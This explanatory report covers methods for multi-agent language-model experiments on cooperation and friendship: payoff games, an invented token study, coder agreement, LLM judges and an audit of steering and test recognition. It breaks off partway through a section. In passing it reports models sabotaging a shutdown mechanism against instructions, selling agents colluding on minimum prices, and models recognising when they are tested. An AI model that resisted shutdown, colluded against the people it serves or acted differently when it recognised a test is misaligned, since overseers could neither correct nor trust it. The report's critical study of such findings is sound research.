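# Designing and interpreting experiments on social behaviour among AI agents

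## What these experiments are and what they are used to claim

In multi-agent experiments with language models, researchers place several AI agents in a shared situation, let them interact for a number of rounds, and record what they do. A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on very large amounts of human writing and then adjust it to follow instructions. Since about 2023, researchers have had these models play economic games against each other, agree on names for things, hold conversations and live in simulated towns. The researchers have reported cooperation, conformity, shared conventions, collusion and friendship among the models.

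The designs come from two older traditions, laboratory studies of people and agent-based modelling. In agent-based modelling, social scientists wrote simple rules for simulated individuals and watched what patterns arose when many of them interacted. In the newer experiments, a language model replaces the hand-written rules and brings in whatever its training text contained about social life.

### From language model to agent

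On its own, a language model cannot take part in anything that lasts longer than one exchange. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the model as a function that takes in a text, called the prompt, returns an answer, and retains nothing. Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the software around the model copies the earlier turns into each new prompt, out of the user's sight.

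An agent is a language model given a role, a memory and a set of actions, and run in a loop by software. The software sends the model a prompt, carries out the action named in the answer, stores the result and repeats. The role is usually a few lines of the prompt. The memory is stored text, all or part of which the software adds to later prompts. The actions are the options the software can recognise and execute, such as contributing twelve tokens, posting a message or walking to the café. When researchers write that an agent cooperated, they mean that the software found the label for the cooperative option in the model's output.

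Linking several agents takes little more than software that copies what one agent wrote into another's next prompt as a message. Agents can also affect each other through a shared environment, such as a common pot of money, a forum or a code repository, that one agent alters and another then reads about. Memory lets an agent respond to a partner's past conduct, which it can do only if its prompt contains some record of that conduct.

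In *Beyond Static Responses*, Haase and Pokutta (2025) place such systems on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, a model answers isolated prompts. Levels 1 to 3 add memory for a consistent role, then goals, then an environment in which the agent can plan and act. Level 4 joins several agents through communication and shared tasks, and level 5 consists of large populations whose members adapt to one another. The experiments in this report have enough agents to belong to the top two levels, but the individual agents are often much simpler than the scale suggests, with just a role, a record of earlier rounds and two options to choose from.

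### One run, round by round

A run is one complete execution of a multi-agent experiment from a fresh start, with all its agents and rounds. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) includes a four-player game in which each run has ten rounds. In each round, the software sends every player a separate prompt that gives the player's number, explains the rules and sets maximising its own score as its sole objective. The player must reply with written reasoning followed by a whole number from 0 to 20, which is the number of tokens it puts into a common pot. No player sees the others' numbers before replying. The software then works out the payoffs and adds the outcome to a history that is included in the next round's prompts. A run produces forty contributions, forty passages of reasoning and four final scores. The next run starts with an empty history, so its agents have no record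 of earlier runs.

Other studies give their agents more or less information. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) gives three agents worked examples of the payoffs, the current round number and a full record of everyone's play. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed 625 agents on a grid and told each one only what its immediate neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round. Researchers normally repeat a run because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary. The three-agent study used ten runs for every combination of model, language and payoff setting.

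### The usual settings

One widely used setting is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the standard payoffs over ten rounds. In each cell, player A's points come first.

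| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, A earns more by defecting, whether B cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. But if both defect in all ten rounds, each ends with 10 points, when each would have earned 30 if both had always cooperated. Repetition matters because a player can respond to a defection in the next round.

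The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. Each of *N* players receives an endowment *e* and contributes some part *c* of it to a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α and divides it equally, so a player ends the round with *e* − *c* + α × (all contributions) / *N*. Contributing nothing is the selfish choice as long as α is smaller than *N*, but the group does best when everybody gives everything (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025). With four players, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.4 to its giver. If all four give 20, each ends with 32. If one of them gives nothing, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. The paper's title finding is that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, become free-riders in this game.

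Agents in the naming game have no conflict of interest. The software pairs them up, each proposes a name for the same thing, and they score if the names match. Each agent uses a record of its past plays to guess what its next partner will propose. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) applied this design to language models. According to the summary in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), the populations reliably settled on one name, which varied between runs, but they collectively favoured certain names in a way that single agents did not. For large populations, the researchers replaced the running models with simulated agents that chose names using probabilities measured once in each model. As these populations grew, the collective bias strengthened until every population that reached agreement settled on the same name.

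Some experiments let agents converse freely, without a payoff table. SOTOPIA, a test environment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, combines 90 social scenarios with 40 characters who have personalities, secrets and relationships, and the agents pursue social goals through conversation. Simulated towns go further. In the best-known one, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, 25 agents keep a running log of what they perceive and do. Before acting, each agent retrieves log entries based on how recent, important and relevant they are, and from time to time it condenses entries into more general conclusions. A user introduced the idea of a Valentine's Day party in one such town, and agents passed on invitations and turned up at the right time. These settings produce the most lifelike records, but researchers have to decide afterwards what counts as friendship or help. In games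 with a payoff table, this is largely settled in advance.

### Four purposes

The same games serve quite different ends. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 such studies, distinguishes four.

Some researchers want to know whether AI agents behave in a certain way unprompted, for instance whether they cooperate when nobody has asked them to. Their results support a claim about the AI only if the instructions don't push the agents towards that behaviour.

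Other experiments use agents as stand-ins for people, to learn whether some factor causes a behaviour in humans. Their results are useful only to the extent that agents react as people would, and sometimes agents do not. When people playing a public goods game can pay to punish each other, their contributions in the final round rise by about twelve tokens. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the same option lowered agents' contributions at every model size tested, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

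In a third group of studies, researchers try to engineer a desired group behaviour. MetaGPT, a system that van Duijn and colleagues discuss, assigns agents the roles of a software company, from product manager to tester, and has them pass documents from one role to the next. It doesn't matter that the instructions prescribe the teamwork, because the aim is only to make it work.

Finally, a study may simply describe what happens in an artificial society with a given set of agents and rules. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) takes roughly this position on the naming game. Critics had called it trivial that an agent repeats a word its memory rules have favoured. The researchers answered that their goal was to study populations of models in an established experimental setting, and that they had never set out to test whether conventions arise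 under arbitrary conditions. This is a fair defence of the study as a description, but it would be a poor defence of the claim that agents form conventions unprompted, since the game rewards them for matching.

The same result can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), agents built on the model Qwen cooperated in all 100 rounds and earned 300 points. This result is enough for a developer who wants agents that cooperate in this game. It also fully describes this small society and is sound evidence of what Qwen does in this game under this prompt. Claims about other prompts need their own test, because when Ye and colleagues changed only the layout of a role description, from prose to a bulleted list, cooperation in one model fell by 76 percentage points.

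The Qwen result fails as evidence about people. The 92 human players in the comparison experiment averaged 212 points. With shuffled partners, the human average was 157, while Qwen again earned 300. A researcher who had used Qwen to predict how changing partners affects human cooperation would have concluded that it has no effect. With Phi, another model in the study, the researcher would have predicted an increase, since Phi's total rose from 177 to 248.

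A model can match people's average behaviour without matching how individuals behave. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared nine models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on the same networks, and continued with the model whose overall cooperation came closest. Its agents reproduced the human pattern of an early decline followed by a plateau, though some of that agreement comes from how the model was selected. The agents varied much less than people did. On the grid, the share of rounds in which a player cooperated had a standard deviation of 0.07 among agents and 0.17 among people. Among players on the grid who had just defected, the relationship between their neighbours' cooperation and their own next move also ran in opposite directions for agents and people. The researchers conclude that such a model may help forecast a group total under conditions close to the original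 experiment, but that studying how individuals respond to incentives requires agreement at the individual level too.

### Why the question matters now, and what makes it hard

These experiments now matter outside social science because agents work alongside other agents in shared codebases and markets. The AI company Anthropic expects that interactions between agents could come to outnumber those that involve people. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched for security flaws in software and coordinated through a shared forum. It also describes a pricing game in which competing sellers, each instructed to maximise its own profit, had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Cooperation is welcome in the first case but harmful in the second. Anyone deploying such a team would like to know whether it has a social disposition,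 meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way towards others across settings. If it does, its behaviour in a test should carry over to the job, but behaviour specific to one game is of little use for predicting what the team will do elsewhere.

The main difficulty is that models trained on human text produce social language whether or not a stable disposition lies behind it. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agents in earlier research on learning agents began as blank slates, so cooperation had to emerge from their interactions. Language-model agents start with extensive knowledge of how people treat each other. Van Duijn and colleagues apply this point to Project Sid, in which up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft became farmers, miners and guards and followed tax rules. Human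 writing is full of farmers, guards and taxes, so the agents may have retrieved this order from their training rather than invented it.

A model's kind words are also weak evidence of how it will act. It can write a caring sentence because such sentences usually follow in such conversations, and the sentence alone doesn't show what the model will do when helping means giving something up. In an experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues, described by van Duijn and colleagues, two players gained by choosing the same option, but each preferred a different one. People typically solve this by taking turns. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict the turn-taking when asked, but in play it chose its own favourite in every round. A researcher who had only asked it about turn-taking might well have expected it to take turns.

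## Stating a claim that can turn out false

The claim "the agents cooperate" is hard to refute because it leaves "cooperate" undefined. A reader could count agents that share their tokens, but also agents that keep their tokens and write warmly about sharing. A researcher can make the claim testable by writing an operational definition that specifies which observable acts count as the behaviour and which do not, and by naming a result that would show the claim to be false.

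Researchers often skip this step. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed work on human-sounding failures of AI systems, such as deception and self-preservation. Two of the benchmarks they discuss measure "situational awareness", roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, in very different ways. One consists of tasks on a Linux computer, and the other consists mostly of questions. They also cite a survey in which four of nine safety benchmarks did not define what they measured. Two studies that use the same word for different measurements can seem to contradict each other even when their findings don't conflict.

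### Cooperative outcomes, choices and dispositions

A cooperative outcome is a result that is good for the group, such as 3 points each in a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers can identify it from the scores, but it can occur without any real cooperation between the agents. Two agents that always choose the option listed first in the prompt will earn 3 points each in every round if "cooperate" is listed first. So will two agents that output gibberish, if the software treats unreadable replies as cooperation.

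A choice is cooperative if it benefits someone else and pays the agent less than another choice it could have made. Whether an act qualifies therefore depends on the payoffs. In the four-player public goods game with a factor of 1.6, an agent gets back 0.4 tokens for each token it contributes, a net loss of 0.6. If the experimenter raises the factor to 5, the agent gets back 1.25 tokens. A purely selfish agent would then contribute everything, so full contributions would not be evidence of cooperation.

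When a game is repeated, cooperating may also be the selfish choice. In the fourth of ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that defects against a partner who will retaliate can lose more in later rounds than it gains in this one. Cooperating is certain to lower the agent's own payoff only when no punishment or reward can follow, as in a final round that the agent knows to be final.

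A model with a cooperative disposition would have to make such choices across settings. More runs of one game don't establish that disposition, since every run repeats the same wording and payoffs. When Ye and colleagues changed a layout, one model's cooperation fell by 76 percentage points. It must have cooperated at least 76% of the time under the original layout, and a researcher who had tested only that layout might well have concluded that it had a cooperative disposition.

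A workable definition for the public goods game would be that an agent cooperates in a round when it contributes at least half of its endowment, even though it gets back less than one token for each token it contributes. This excludes promises, contributions required by the rules, and replies that the software could not parse.

The definition must also specify which replies count toward the total. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in language models, keeps refusals in the total where refusing is the desired response and excludes them where the researchers need an answer to compare with a reference. The same choice affects results in a game. If 60 of 100 hypothetical replies cooperate, 20 defect and 20 decline to play, the cooperation rate is 60% with the refusals included and 75% without them.

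Another ambiguity is whether a claim concerns capability or propensity. "The agents can cooperate" describes what they manage when the instructions ask for it, while "the agents tend to cooperate" describes what they do when the choice is open. To test capability, a researcher may ask for cooperation outright, reward it and count the best of several attempts, but any of these would ruin a test of propensity. In Akata's game, GPT-4 correctly predicted turn-taking but then failed to take turns itself, which shows that capability and propensity can differ widely. An agent that defects may also have misread the payoff table, so a low cooperation rate is evidence of a selfish tendency only if the same model can work out the payoff of each option when asked.

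### What counts as friendship

Friendship is harder to define, and the most useful guidance comes from researchers who study animals. They can't ask a baboon who its friends are, so they rely on acts that an observer can count. They use "friendship" to mean a lasting bond between two particular individuals, which in some species continues for years. The two may be relatives or unrelated, and one may help the other now and receive help much later.

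*Network connections, dyadic bonds and fitness in wild female baboons* (Cheney, Silk and Seyfarth, 2016) drew on seven years of observations of 49 adult females in Botswana. The group travelled together, so every female came near every other daily, yet each formed close bonds with only a few. Proximity alone was therefore a poor sign of a bond. Dominance rank and the presence of relatives did not fully explain why some females had stronger bonds than others.

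Observers turn such records into a number with the dyadic composite sociality index (DSI), which compares one pair of animals with the average pair in its group. For animals *x* and *y* and *d* kinds of friendly behaviour, the formula is

DSI(*x*, *y*) = (1/*d*) × Σ *fᵢ*(*x*, *y*) / *mᵢ*

Here *fᵢ*(*x*, *y*) is how often, or for how long, the pair showed behaviour *i*, *mᵢ* is the average of *fᵢ* over all pairs, and the sum runs over all *d* behaviours. An exactly average pair scores 1. *Individual differences in co-representation in three monkey species* uses two behaviours, grooming and sitting in contact. *Male–male social bonding, coalitionary support and reproductive success in wild Guinea baboons* adds close approaches, counting only those not followed by another social behaviour within ten seconds, so that an approach that led to grooming would not count twice.

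The same calculation works for agents that can give each other tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average pair in a group exchanged gifts in 6 rounds and passed 20 tokens in total, while agents A and B exchanged gifts in 15 rounds and passed 70 tokens. Their index is (15/6 + 70/20) / 2 = (2.5 + 3.5) / 2 = 3, so by this measure their bond is three times as strong as the average pair's.

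The index is purely relative, a weakness that matters more for agents than for baboons. If every pair doubles its gifts, the *f* values and the averages all double, and every index stays the same. A group that hardly gives anything can therefore contain a pair with an index of 3, and some pairs will score above 1 in any group unless all the pairs are identical. If the average pair exchanged two gifts, a pair that exchanged six by chance would score 3 on that behaviour. A pair with a high index is a candidate friendship that needs further tests.

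One such test is whether the pattern lasts. Researchers could compute the index separately for the first and second halves of a run and check that the same pairs stand out in both. They can't assume this will happen. Cheney and colleagues calculated four measures of each female's position in the wider network, and only one, which reflects how well connected her partners are, was significantly consistent from year to year.

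Under these criteria, an AI agent shows friendship towards another if it gives up more of value for that agent than it would for others, keeps doing so over many rounds, and still does so when the other can't repay. General generosity doesn't count, nor do warm messages or an exchange of equal gifts each round. Kinship has no exact counterpart among agents, but two agents that run on the same model with the same role description resemble kin, since they tend to produce similar text and make similar choices. Duration also differs for agents, because their bonds can last only as long as the record of them stays in the prompt.

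### When "friends" means names picked from a list

A well-known study, *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024), used the word in a much weaker sense. Papachristou and Yuan tested whether language models form networks with the same patterns as human ones. They gave the model the task "to select a set of people to be friends with", showed it its own profile and those of the candidates, and asked it to name the candidates it chose, with a reason for each.

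In one experiment, Papachristou and Yuan randomly assigned a hobby, favourite colour and location to each of 50 simulated people, who could each form up to five links. They used the assortativity coefficient to measure whether similar people linked to each other. It is 0 when links are unrelated to an attribute and 1 when every link joins two people who share it. The coefficient was positive for all the models tested. Favourite colour mattered about as much as hobby, which surprised the researchers, while a randomly assigned lucky number mattered less. The models also favoured candidates who already had many links and candidates with whom they shared neighbours.

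Papachristou and Yuan relate the result on colours to experiments in which people favour members of their own group even when the grouping is trivial. A plainer reading is that the prompt asked for friends and supplied three facts about each candidate, so matching those facts was almost the only way to make a choice that wasn't arbitrary. The comparison with random choice, which the study uses for its tests of popularity and shared neighbours, can't show which reading is right. It shows only that the model didn't ignore the list, which is true on either reading.

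The study meets almost none of the criteria from animal research. The chooser gave nothing up, the pair had no shared past, and no later round tested whether the link affected behaviour. In an additional check, the chosen person had to confirm the link, and always did. The study is decent evidence that models asked to pick friends from a list favour similar and well-connected candidates, but it is no evidence that agents become friends. Someone who wants to generate artificial networks may need only the first claim.

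### The token study

An experiment on friendship needs a shared past, a real sacrifice and a moment when repayment is impossible. The token study is an invented experiment with these features, and all its numbers are invented too, including those in the design.

Eight agents play for 30 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 10 tokens and decides how many to keep, how many to give away, and to whom. The prompt states that an agent's score is the number of tokens it holds at the end. Without a goal like this, an agent would lose nothing of value by giving tokens away, because tokens have value for an agent only if its instructions give them value.

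After round 30, the software identifies each player's long-standing partner, which is the agent with which the player has the highest sociality index. It then introduces a newcomer whose visible record shows the same number of gifts as the partner's, of the same sizes and in the same rounds. The newcomer's gifts went to agents in another group, so the player has no history with it. The software announces that neither the partner nor the newcomer can give tokens any more and that this is the last decision of the run. The player receives 10 final tokens, which it can keep or give to either agent.

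The outcome measure, F, is the number of tokens a player gives to the partner minus the number it gives to the newcomer. A player that gives 4 to the partner and 1 to the newcomer has an F of 3, and a player that gives 5 to each has an F of 0. The software asks each of the eight players to choose separately, then averages their differences to get one F for the run.

The claim is that F is at least 1 on average, which means that a shared past is worth at least a tenth of the final endowment. The researchers compute a 95% interval from all runs, a range built by a method that would capture the true average in 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. If the interval lies wholly below 1, the claim has failed. Three invented results show how the rule works:

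| Invented 95% interval for F | Verdict on the claim that F is at least 1 |
|---|---|
| 1.3 to 2.4 | Supported |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | Failed |
| −0.3 to 1.8 | Undecided |

The interval from 0.2 to 0.7 excludes zero, so many papers would report it as a statistically significant preference for the partner. Under the rule, however, it refutes the claim, because the preference is real but smaller than the researchers had said would matter. The figure of 1 is a judgement, and another team might defend 0.5 or 2. But the researchers must commit to a figure before they see the data, which is the purpose of pre-registration.

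A positive F could still have several causes. Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. The study's researchers discussed this as self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. Researchers can guard against this mistake by writing down the rival explanations early, along with what each predicts.

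| Explanation | Prediction for the final choice |
|---|---|
| Friendship, as defined above | F is at least 1, whatever the labels, the order of the names or the state of accounts |
| General generosity | Both receive tokens, F is near 0 |
| Reward for a generous record | Both receive the same, because the records match, and F is near 0 |
| Hope of repayment | Neither receives much, F is near 0 |
| Settling a debt | F is positive only where the partner has given more than it received |
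| Habit | F is positive, and the partner's gift repeats the amount from recent rounds |
| Steering by labels | F is positive if the prompt says "partner" or "friend", and shrinks under neutral names |
| Position in the list | F changes sign when the two names swap places |
| Same model or role | F is positive only for pairs that share a model or a role description |
| Recognition of a friendship test | F is positive in a familiar-looking setting and shrinks when the researchers disguise it |

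General generosity, a good record and hope of repayment all predict an F near 0, so a clearly positive F in the basic design is evidence against them. Debt, habit, labels, list position, shared roles and recognition can each produce a positive F, just as friendship can. To separate them from friendship, researchers need versions of the experiment in which the predictions differ. Swapping the two names takes no extra effort and belongs in every run. Most of the other explanations need their own control condition.

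### Which sentence each kind of evidence permits

Suppose that F is 1.8 (an invented result). Gupta and colleagues sort evidence into three levels by the type of claim it supports. These levels fit multi-agent experiments well, and we can use them to decide how much the researchers may claim from this result.

| Level | What it establishes | Sentence it would permit in the token study |
|---|---|---|
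| Behavioural | What the model does in a given setting, under a given way of scoring | "In this game, agents gave the partner 1.8 tokens more than an equally generous newcomer." (invented) |
| Functional | What the behaviour causes downstream, reliably and in a realistic setting | "Agents' preference for old partners makes teams pass over better-qualified newcomers." |
| Causal-mechanistic | Why the behaviour happens | "The record of shared rounds causes the preference." |

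Behavioural evidence is always tied to the conditions of the experiment, so a sentence that omits "in this game" says more than the result supports. The functional sentence requires a separate experiment that finds an effect on a team's work, repeated with other prompts and tasks. To support the causal sentence, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the shared rounds from the agent's memory, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether F falls to zero.

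Research on baboons shows how easily the functional step can go wrong. Several studies had found that infants of more sociable mothers survived better, which suggested that friendships protect infants. *Re-evaluating the relationship between female social bonds and infant survival* (Creighton, Lerch and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the link in a Kenyan population. Young infants attract other females, so a mother has more company if her infant survives. The more sociable mothers lost fewer infants when the researchers measured grooming with other females over the six months after birth, but more when they measured it over the six months before the infant's death or first birthday.

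Creighton and colleagues then built 1,000 artificial data sets in which a mother's sociability could not affect survival but an infant's presence did affect her social life. The associations in the real data fell within the range found in these sets. After the researchers accounted for the mothers' changing circumstances, the positive link between sociability and survival disappeared. Careful measurement had shown that the bonds existed, but not what effect they had. Researchers studying a team of agents could also mistake an effect for a cause, because agents may exchange more tokens and friendly messages as a result of succeeding at a task.

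A causal-mechanistic claim is about why agents behave as they do, and Gupta and colleagues allow the cause to be a line in the prompt, something in the training, the surrounding software or a component inside the model. An experiment that removes the shared rounds from memory can support a claim about the record, but it doesn't show how the model turns that record into a gift. As an example of evidence for an internal cause, Gupta and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues, who located a pattern in the internal activity of several models and removed it. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests, while their general abilities hardly changed. A researcher can report F without evidence of this sort, but needs it, along with a definition of attachment, to claim that the agents gave more *because they were attached to their partners*.

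A study does not have to progress through all the levels. A narrow causal finding can stand without evidence of wider consequences, and behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring a system. Some people object that demands for stronger evidence delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues accept that acting on uncertain evidence is sometimes right, but hold that researchers should still describe it as uncertain. This seems right, especially for studies of friendship between agents, where waiting for another experiment does little harm.

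### Acts, words and written reasons

A big advantage of F is that software can count it. Most of what agents produce in social experiments is text, which needs interpretation and which agents can write without giving anything up. Messages are still useful evidence when researchers can link them to actions. If an agent promises 5 tokens and gives 2, both numbers are on record, and the share of promised tokens it gives is a better measure than how warmly it worded the promise.

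Some researchers give agents questionnaires with items such as "How close do you feel to Agent 4, from 1 to 7?" The agent generates its answer from the same record of past rounds that everyone else can read. Researchers can therefore give that record to a separate model and ask it, as an outside reader, to rate how close the two agents are. If its ratings match the agents' own, the questionnaire is evidence only of what the transcript suggests to a reader. The agents' ratings are more interesting if they predict gifts that the transcript alone does not. Researchers should ask about closeness after the final choice, because the question enters the agent's memory and may prompt the gift they want to observe.

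The reasoning that agents write before or after a decision is limited evidence of why they made it, even though it reads like an explanation. In the answer format that Papachristou and Yuan prescribed, the name of the chosen friend came before the reason. A language model writes from left to right, so the written reason could not have contributed to the choice. Reasoning that comes first can influence the decision, but it may leave out things that mattered, such as the order of the names.

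Gupta and colleagues recommend treating an agent's explanations of its choices as hypotheses that need independent evidence. Suppose an agent writes that it gives 6 tokens to Agent 4 "because she stood by me in round 12". The researchers can rerun the final choice, changing only round 12. If the agent still gives 6 tokens, the stated reason was not necessary for the gift.

### Agreement between coders

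When text has to be turned into data, people called coders sort it into categories by written rules. They should work blind, meaning without knowing the hypothesis or which condition a message came from. A coder who knows that a message went to an old partner will more easily see friendship in it. Blinding the coders in the token study requires removing names, round numbers and phrases such as "after all these rounds", then shuffling the messages to partners and newcomers together.

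Two coders should label the same messages independently, so that the researchers can measure how far the rules lead different people to the same answer. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when one category is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In this formula, *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each coder had used each category just as often, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In an invented example, two coders read 200 messages and mark whether each message contains a concrete offer of help.

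| | Coder B: offer | Coder B: no offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: offer** | 20 | 10 |
| **Coder A: no offer** | 10 | 160 |

The two raters agree on 180 of 200 messages, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each marks 30 messages, or 15%, as offers. By chance, both would say "offer" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of cases and "no offer" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so *p*ₑ is their sum, 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

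That is much less impressive than 90%. The coders agreed on only half of the 40 messages that at least one of them marked as an offer. If offers had made up half of all messages, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. A coder who marked every message "no offer" without reading it would have agreed with coder A on 85% of the messages, with a kappa of 0.

### Language models as judges

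Human coding is slow, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies what other models wrote. Gupta and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the judge. They had trained a small model on conversations that expressed unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, to see whether this would make its answers to unrelated questions harmful. A judge scored how well each answer fitted human values from 0 to 100, and low scores, with a cut-off of 30, counted as misaligned. The researchers then rescored the same answers with another judge, and tried both counting and not counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned.

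| Judge | Misaligned if below 30 | Misaligned if 30 or below |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.02% | 12.87% |

The misalignment rate rose from 3.7% to 12.9% even though the answers stayed the same. Under one judge, changing only how the number 30 was treated multiplied the rate by two and a half.

This happens because judges tend to give round scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that scored more than four fifths of the responses at either 20 or 30, again with the cut-off at 30. A rate calculated this way is close to a count of how often the judge wrote one particular number. The researchers switched to the average score as their main measure, which proved steadier. Gupta and colleagues instead averaged the judge's possible scores for each response, weighted by the probability it assigned to each score.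 The result almost never lands exactly on 30. With GPT-4o mini, this method gave a rate of 5.88% under both rules.

Some findings hold across different cut-offs or judges. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a later phase of training reduced misaligned answers at all five cut-offs tried, from 20 to 40, though the reduction grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points across that range. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), one judge gave 81% of its scores at 0 or 10, and another only 39%. They still ranked the answers in a broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be the same order). Both judges' scores also differed in the same direction between two groups of models, though the gap was about twice as large for one judge as for the other.

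Changing the judge tends to affect comparisons less than absolute rates. If the researchers in the token study have a judge rate messages for friendliness, "messages to the partner scored higher than messages to the newcomer" is a safer result than "62% of messages were friendly" (an invented figure). The comparison is still unreliable if the judge can tell which messages went to the partner, so the judge needs to be blind to the recipient, just as a human coder would.

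The judge's instructions can also affect its judgements. Many judge prompts in misalignment research say that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this may amplify the judge's biases. Similarly, a prompt that mentions a study of friendship could make the judge more likely to find friendliness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses a more careful procedure, with two judges from different model families and a test of whether the ranking of models holds across 15 combinations of cut-offs.

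High agreement between a judge and human coders is reassuring only if the material they labelled was sound. DeceptionBench, a collection of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive, reports 97.1% agreement with humans. Gupta and colleagues read the scenarios and found 27 in which at least one version of the prompt omitted a fact the model needed. In one, a client asks an assistant to show the tax authority a certificate for a charitable donation. According to the judge's notes, the donation never took place, but the prompt doesn't mention this. A model that hands over the certificate has followed a reasonable request, but under the notes this counts as deception.

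## Building a setting that does not give the answer away

A precise definition and a careful scoring rule can't fix an experiment whose prompt tells the agents what to do. In the token study, a line such as "loyal friends look after each other" would probably raise F, but the extra gifts would be evidence only that the model follows instructions. Steering is wording or available actions that push agents towards the result the researcher wants. It is often subtler than that line. The prompt may call the long-standing partner "your friend", or the menu may offer three ways to give tokens and no way to keep them. Simulated worlds that offer crimes as ready-made actions have the same problem.

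Even a neutrally worded prompt can describe an experiment that appears in the model's training text. Many textbooks and papers print the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, usually along with what people did. The presence of an experiment or its known results in the training text is called data leakage. It makes recognition possible, meaning that a model can identify which known experiment or theory it is being tested on.

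Leakage and recognition can occur separately. A model may reproduce a familiar result without identifying the experiment, much as people can finish a proverb without knowing where it comes from. It may also identify the experiment and still base its choices on the payoffs in the prompt. Much of the argument about these studies depends on this difference.

### What an audit of 576 studies found

*The PIMMUR Principles* (September 2026 version) provides the most extensive evidence on both faults. The audit team searched four databases for work published between December 2022 and May 2026 and found 350 papers containing 576 studies. It scored each study against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

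| Principle | What it asks for | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents do, not to statistics that the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry something over from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt contains only what the simulation needs in order to run | 46.7% |
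| Unawareness | Models can't work out from the prompt what the experiment is | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people, not only with a theoretical model | 36.1% |

The team found that 91.1% of the studies broke at least one principle and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. The remaining papers left out information the team needed. The percentages in the table don't account for these gaps, so the team treats them as upper limits because it reasonably suspects that unpublished prompts are worse than published ones. However, a study can break a principle that is irrelevant to its claim, so 91.1% is not the share of studies with wrong conclusions.

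To measure how often models recognise an experiment, the team showed six recent models the original instructions from each study, told them to set those instructions aside, and asked what the experiment was. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. The rate was 84% for games with explicit payoffs but only 25% for open-ended agent societies, which have no single textbook result to recall.

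The instruction in this test to "name the social phenomenon that the user is studying on you" reveals that there is a study and a phenomenon to find. The 65.2% therefore measures what models can identify when asked, and they may notice less on their own. The team also reports that earlier models recognised 50.8% of experiments in a pilot review, and concludes that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the pilot covered 39 papers selected in a different way, so some of the increase may come from the choice of papers.

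To check for steering, the same six models read each prompt together with the study's stated goal and judged whether the prompt pushed agents towards that goal. On average they flagged 50.6% of the prompts, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. On a sample of 33 studies, agreement with the human verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Models and people disagreed partly because the models flagged personality descriptions, which people accepted as a legitimate way to make agents differ. The 50.6% figure is therefore a rough estimate that depends heavily on the judge. A researcher can use models to find suspicious sentences, but a person should decide which ones to remove.

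### Five experiments run again

To test whether the flagged sentences affected the results, the audit team reran five published experiments, each with its original prompts and with a redesigned version.

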